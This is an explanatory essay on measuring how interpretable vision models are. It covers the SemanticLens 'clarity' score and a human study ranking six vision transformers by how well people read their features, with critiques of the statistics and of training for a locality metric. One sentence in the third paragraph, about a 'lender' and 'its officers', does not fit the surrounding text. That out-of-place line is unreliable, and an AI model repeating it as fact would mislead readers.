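In vision models, the question is often whether people can tell what a single neuron or feature responds to. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, compute this from the image patches that activate a neuron most. A second model, such as CLIP, turns each patch into a vector $v_i$, so that patches with similar meaning get similar directions. The neuron's clarity is the average similarity of all pairs among its $n$ patches:

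$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j).$$

If three patches all show striped fur and the similarities between them are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the clarity is their average, 0.8. If one of the three shows a bus instead, two of the similarities drop, which lowers the clarity. Related measures cover how similar two neurons are, how redundant a group of neurons is, and whether one neuron responds to several different things (polysemanticity).

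Dreyer and colleagues ran separate user studies for clarity, similarity and polysemanticity, with more than 218 online workers in total. The computed measures correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74, which is high enough to be very useful. If that correlation also held for extreme cases, picking the best of 500 candidates by computed score would gain about 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 from picking the best of ten measured perfectly.

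In another task, workers had to find the odd one out of three concepts, and the computed measures often did better than the workers. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that computed measures can even be more reliable than people, though they add that paid workers tend to hurry. Outperforming people would also have a drawback for the lender, because a score based on patterns its officers would miss will rate a model as clearer than they find it.

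The team then used the measures to compare ways of training. Dropout made the neurons of one type of network clearer but also more redundant, and had little effect on two other types. An L1 penalty on the neurons' activity improved all the measures.

These improvements are in the computed measures, so the method still needs the final test with people. Clarity depends only on the patches that activate a neuron most, so it could plausibly improve without the neuron becoming easier for people to understand. For example, a penalty on activity could leave a neuron whose strongest activations are all on striped fur, while weaker activations on buses and fences still affect the network's output. The researchers could test for this by showing people neurons from networks trained with and without the penalty, including images from the middle of each neuron's activation range, and asking them to predict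 where else each neuron will respond.

### Which vision models people can read

Colin and colleagues compared six whole models by asking people directly. All six were vision transformers, a common type of network for images. Two were trained on labelled images (ViT-S and ViT-B), and four were foundation models, which learn from broad data for many later uses (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP). The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into features that ideally each stand for one thing, to extract 3,840 features from ViT-S and 7,680 from each of the other models. They then kept the features that mattered most for each model's predictions on 559 images, between 545 and 1,305 per model.

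Participants saw what activates a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image or described the feature in words. Neither task had a second image to rule out, which avoids the flaw in the older test. The researchers collected over 15,000 responses and analysed the roughly 13,400 that came from the 377 people who passed their quality checks.

On the clicking task, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, ViT-B scored highest at 86, followed by ViT-S at 80.3, CLIP at 79.7, DINOv3 at 79.6, SigLIP at 71.4 and DINOv2 at 71. People's descriptions of ViT-B's features also agreed more with each other, and fitted the images better, than their descriptions of any foundation model's features. People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last in the clicking task, so a survey of how well they *felt* they understood the features would have been misleading.

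The researchers next looked for properties that predict these human scores. They found no statistically significant correlation with performance on three standard vision tasks. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and capability are largely unrelated, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlation between classification accuracy and scores on the clicking task was −0.48, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.9 to 0.5. All six correlations with classification and segmentation (marking out the objects in an image) were negative, so the study could easily have missed a real trade-off. It is safer to conclude that good performance does not guarantee that people can interpret a model.

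Two other properties did correlate with the human scores. One was locality, the degree to which a feature responds to a small part of the image, which correlated at 0.91 with clicking and at 0.99 and 0.82 with the two measures of people's descriptions. The other was coarse semantic alignment, the degree to which the model groups things into the same broad categories as people do, such as treating a buffalo as closer to a spider than to grass. Its correlations were 0.84 to 0.85 on the main dataset used to test it, but lower and not significant on a second dataset. Agreement with people about fine visual details did not predict interpretability.

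Six of the 27 correlations in the main results were significant, when one or two would be expected by chance. But the three human measures are closely related, so one coincidence among six models could make a property look significant three times. Colin and colleagues also note that locality and alignment may be correlated in these models, which makes it hard to tell which of the two matters.

One proposal is to train future models to have local features and human-like broad categories. DINOv3, whose training explicitly promotes local features, scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2, which gives the proposal some support. But DINOv3 still scored below ViT-B, and the two DINO models may differ in other ways that affect people's scores. Comparing six finished models can't show what would happen if locality became a training target.

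The measure of locality also leaves room for a model to score well without becoming clearer. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, it is

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_i |x_i| \big/ \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

which is 0 if the feature responds equally everywhere and 1 if it responds at a single pixel. With 100 pixels, a feature that responds equally at four of them scores $(10 - 2)/9 \approx 0.89$. The position of the four pixels makes no difference. They can form a small square over a dog's eye or sit in the four corners of the image, where they would tell a person nothing. In the six models, high locality probably did mean one compact area, because nothing in their training rewarded this formula. A network trained to maximise it could satisfy it with scattered points.

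Researchers could test this directly by training the same network twice on the same data, with and without an added reward for locality. New participants would click and describe features from both networks, and the researchers would report accuracy alongside the human scores. A third network, trained with a reward for broad human categories instead of locality, would show which property was worth training for.
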